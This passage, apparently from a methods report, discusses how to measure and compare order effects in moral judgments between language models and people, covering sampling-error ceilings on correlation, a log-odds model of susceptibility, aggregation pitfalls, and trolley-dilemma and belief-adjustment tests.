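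The experimenter can then ask whether order matters most on the same sets for the model as for people. Sampling error in the human data limits the correlation that even a perfect model could reach. Suppose the true order effects differ between sets with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 150 people see each order of each set. Each human estimate then has a standard error of up to about 5.8 points, so a model with exactly the true human effects would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the measured ones. A model's correlation should therefore be compared with 0.87 rather than 1.

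#### One scale for effect sizes

The doctor task shows why an effect size that depends on the spread of answers is a poor common scale. Percentage points are easier to compare, but they hide shifts near 0% and 100%. Huang fits each model's choices with a formula that separates susceptibility from firmness:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\theta \pm m}{s}$$

Here p is the probability of choosing an action, θ is the model's position on it from −1 to 1, m is the push from the way the question is presented, and s sets how gradually p changes with θ. In a made-up model with m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, reversing the presentation of an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) changes p from 12% to 88%. When θ is 0.8, the same reversal changes p only from 99.75% to 99.995%. Both shifts equal 4 on the log-odds scale because the push is equally strong in both cases.

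Log-odds can also mislead when they are calculated from a group's average. Suppose half of a group have a 95% chance of calling an act wrong and the other half have a 5% chance. If changing the order of the cases raises everyone's log-odds by 1, the group's average rises only from 50% to about 55%. That is a shift of 0.21 in log-odds, so the group looks about five times as stable as its members. A fair comparison would therefore report both percentage points and log-odds, along with an estimate of how firmly individual people hold their views.

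### Human-like patterns and a shared direction

If people and a model both give the last case more weight, we can conclude little about how either learns. Two unrelated learners would agree on the direction of an order effect half the time by chance. The causes might also differ, since people might forget earlier cases while a model might repeat the last case's label. Testing ten sets of cases, each with a clear human order effect, would be more informative, because a model that guessed the directions would match at least nine only about 1% of the time. Even if the directions matched, a model whose effects were several times larger than people's would not behave like them.

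Stronger evidence would come from testing models under conditions that change or remove the human effect. In the trolley studies, Push lowered approval of Switch much more than Switch changed approval of Push, and the effect on Switch disappeared when the push saved nobody. An experimenter could give a model the same dilemmas in one conversation, keep its earlier verdicts in the context, and test for both results. A model that disapproved of Switch after any unpleasant story would also approve of Switch less after Push, but its approval would still drop when the push saved nobody.

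Because the experimenter supplies the verdicts in labeled cases, the trolley results can't serve as the benchmark for them. The belief-adjustment model could provide one. It predicts that when evidence is short, simple and mixed, people give more weight to later items if they judge after each one, but to earlier items if they judge only at the end. A language model that switched in the same way, on the same sets of cases and by a similar amount, would resemble people much more closely than one that always favored the end of its prompt. This test first needs human data on labeled moral cases, because the prediction comes from experiments on other kinds of evidence.
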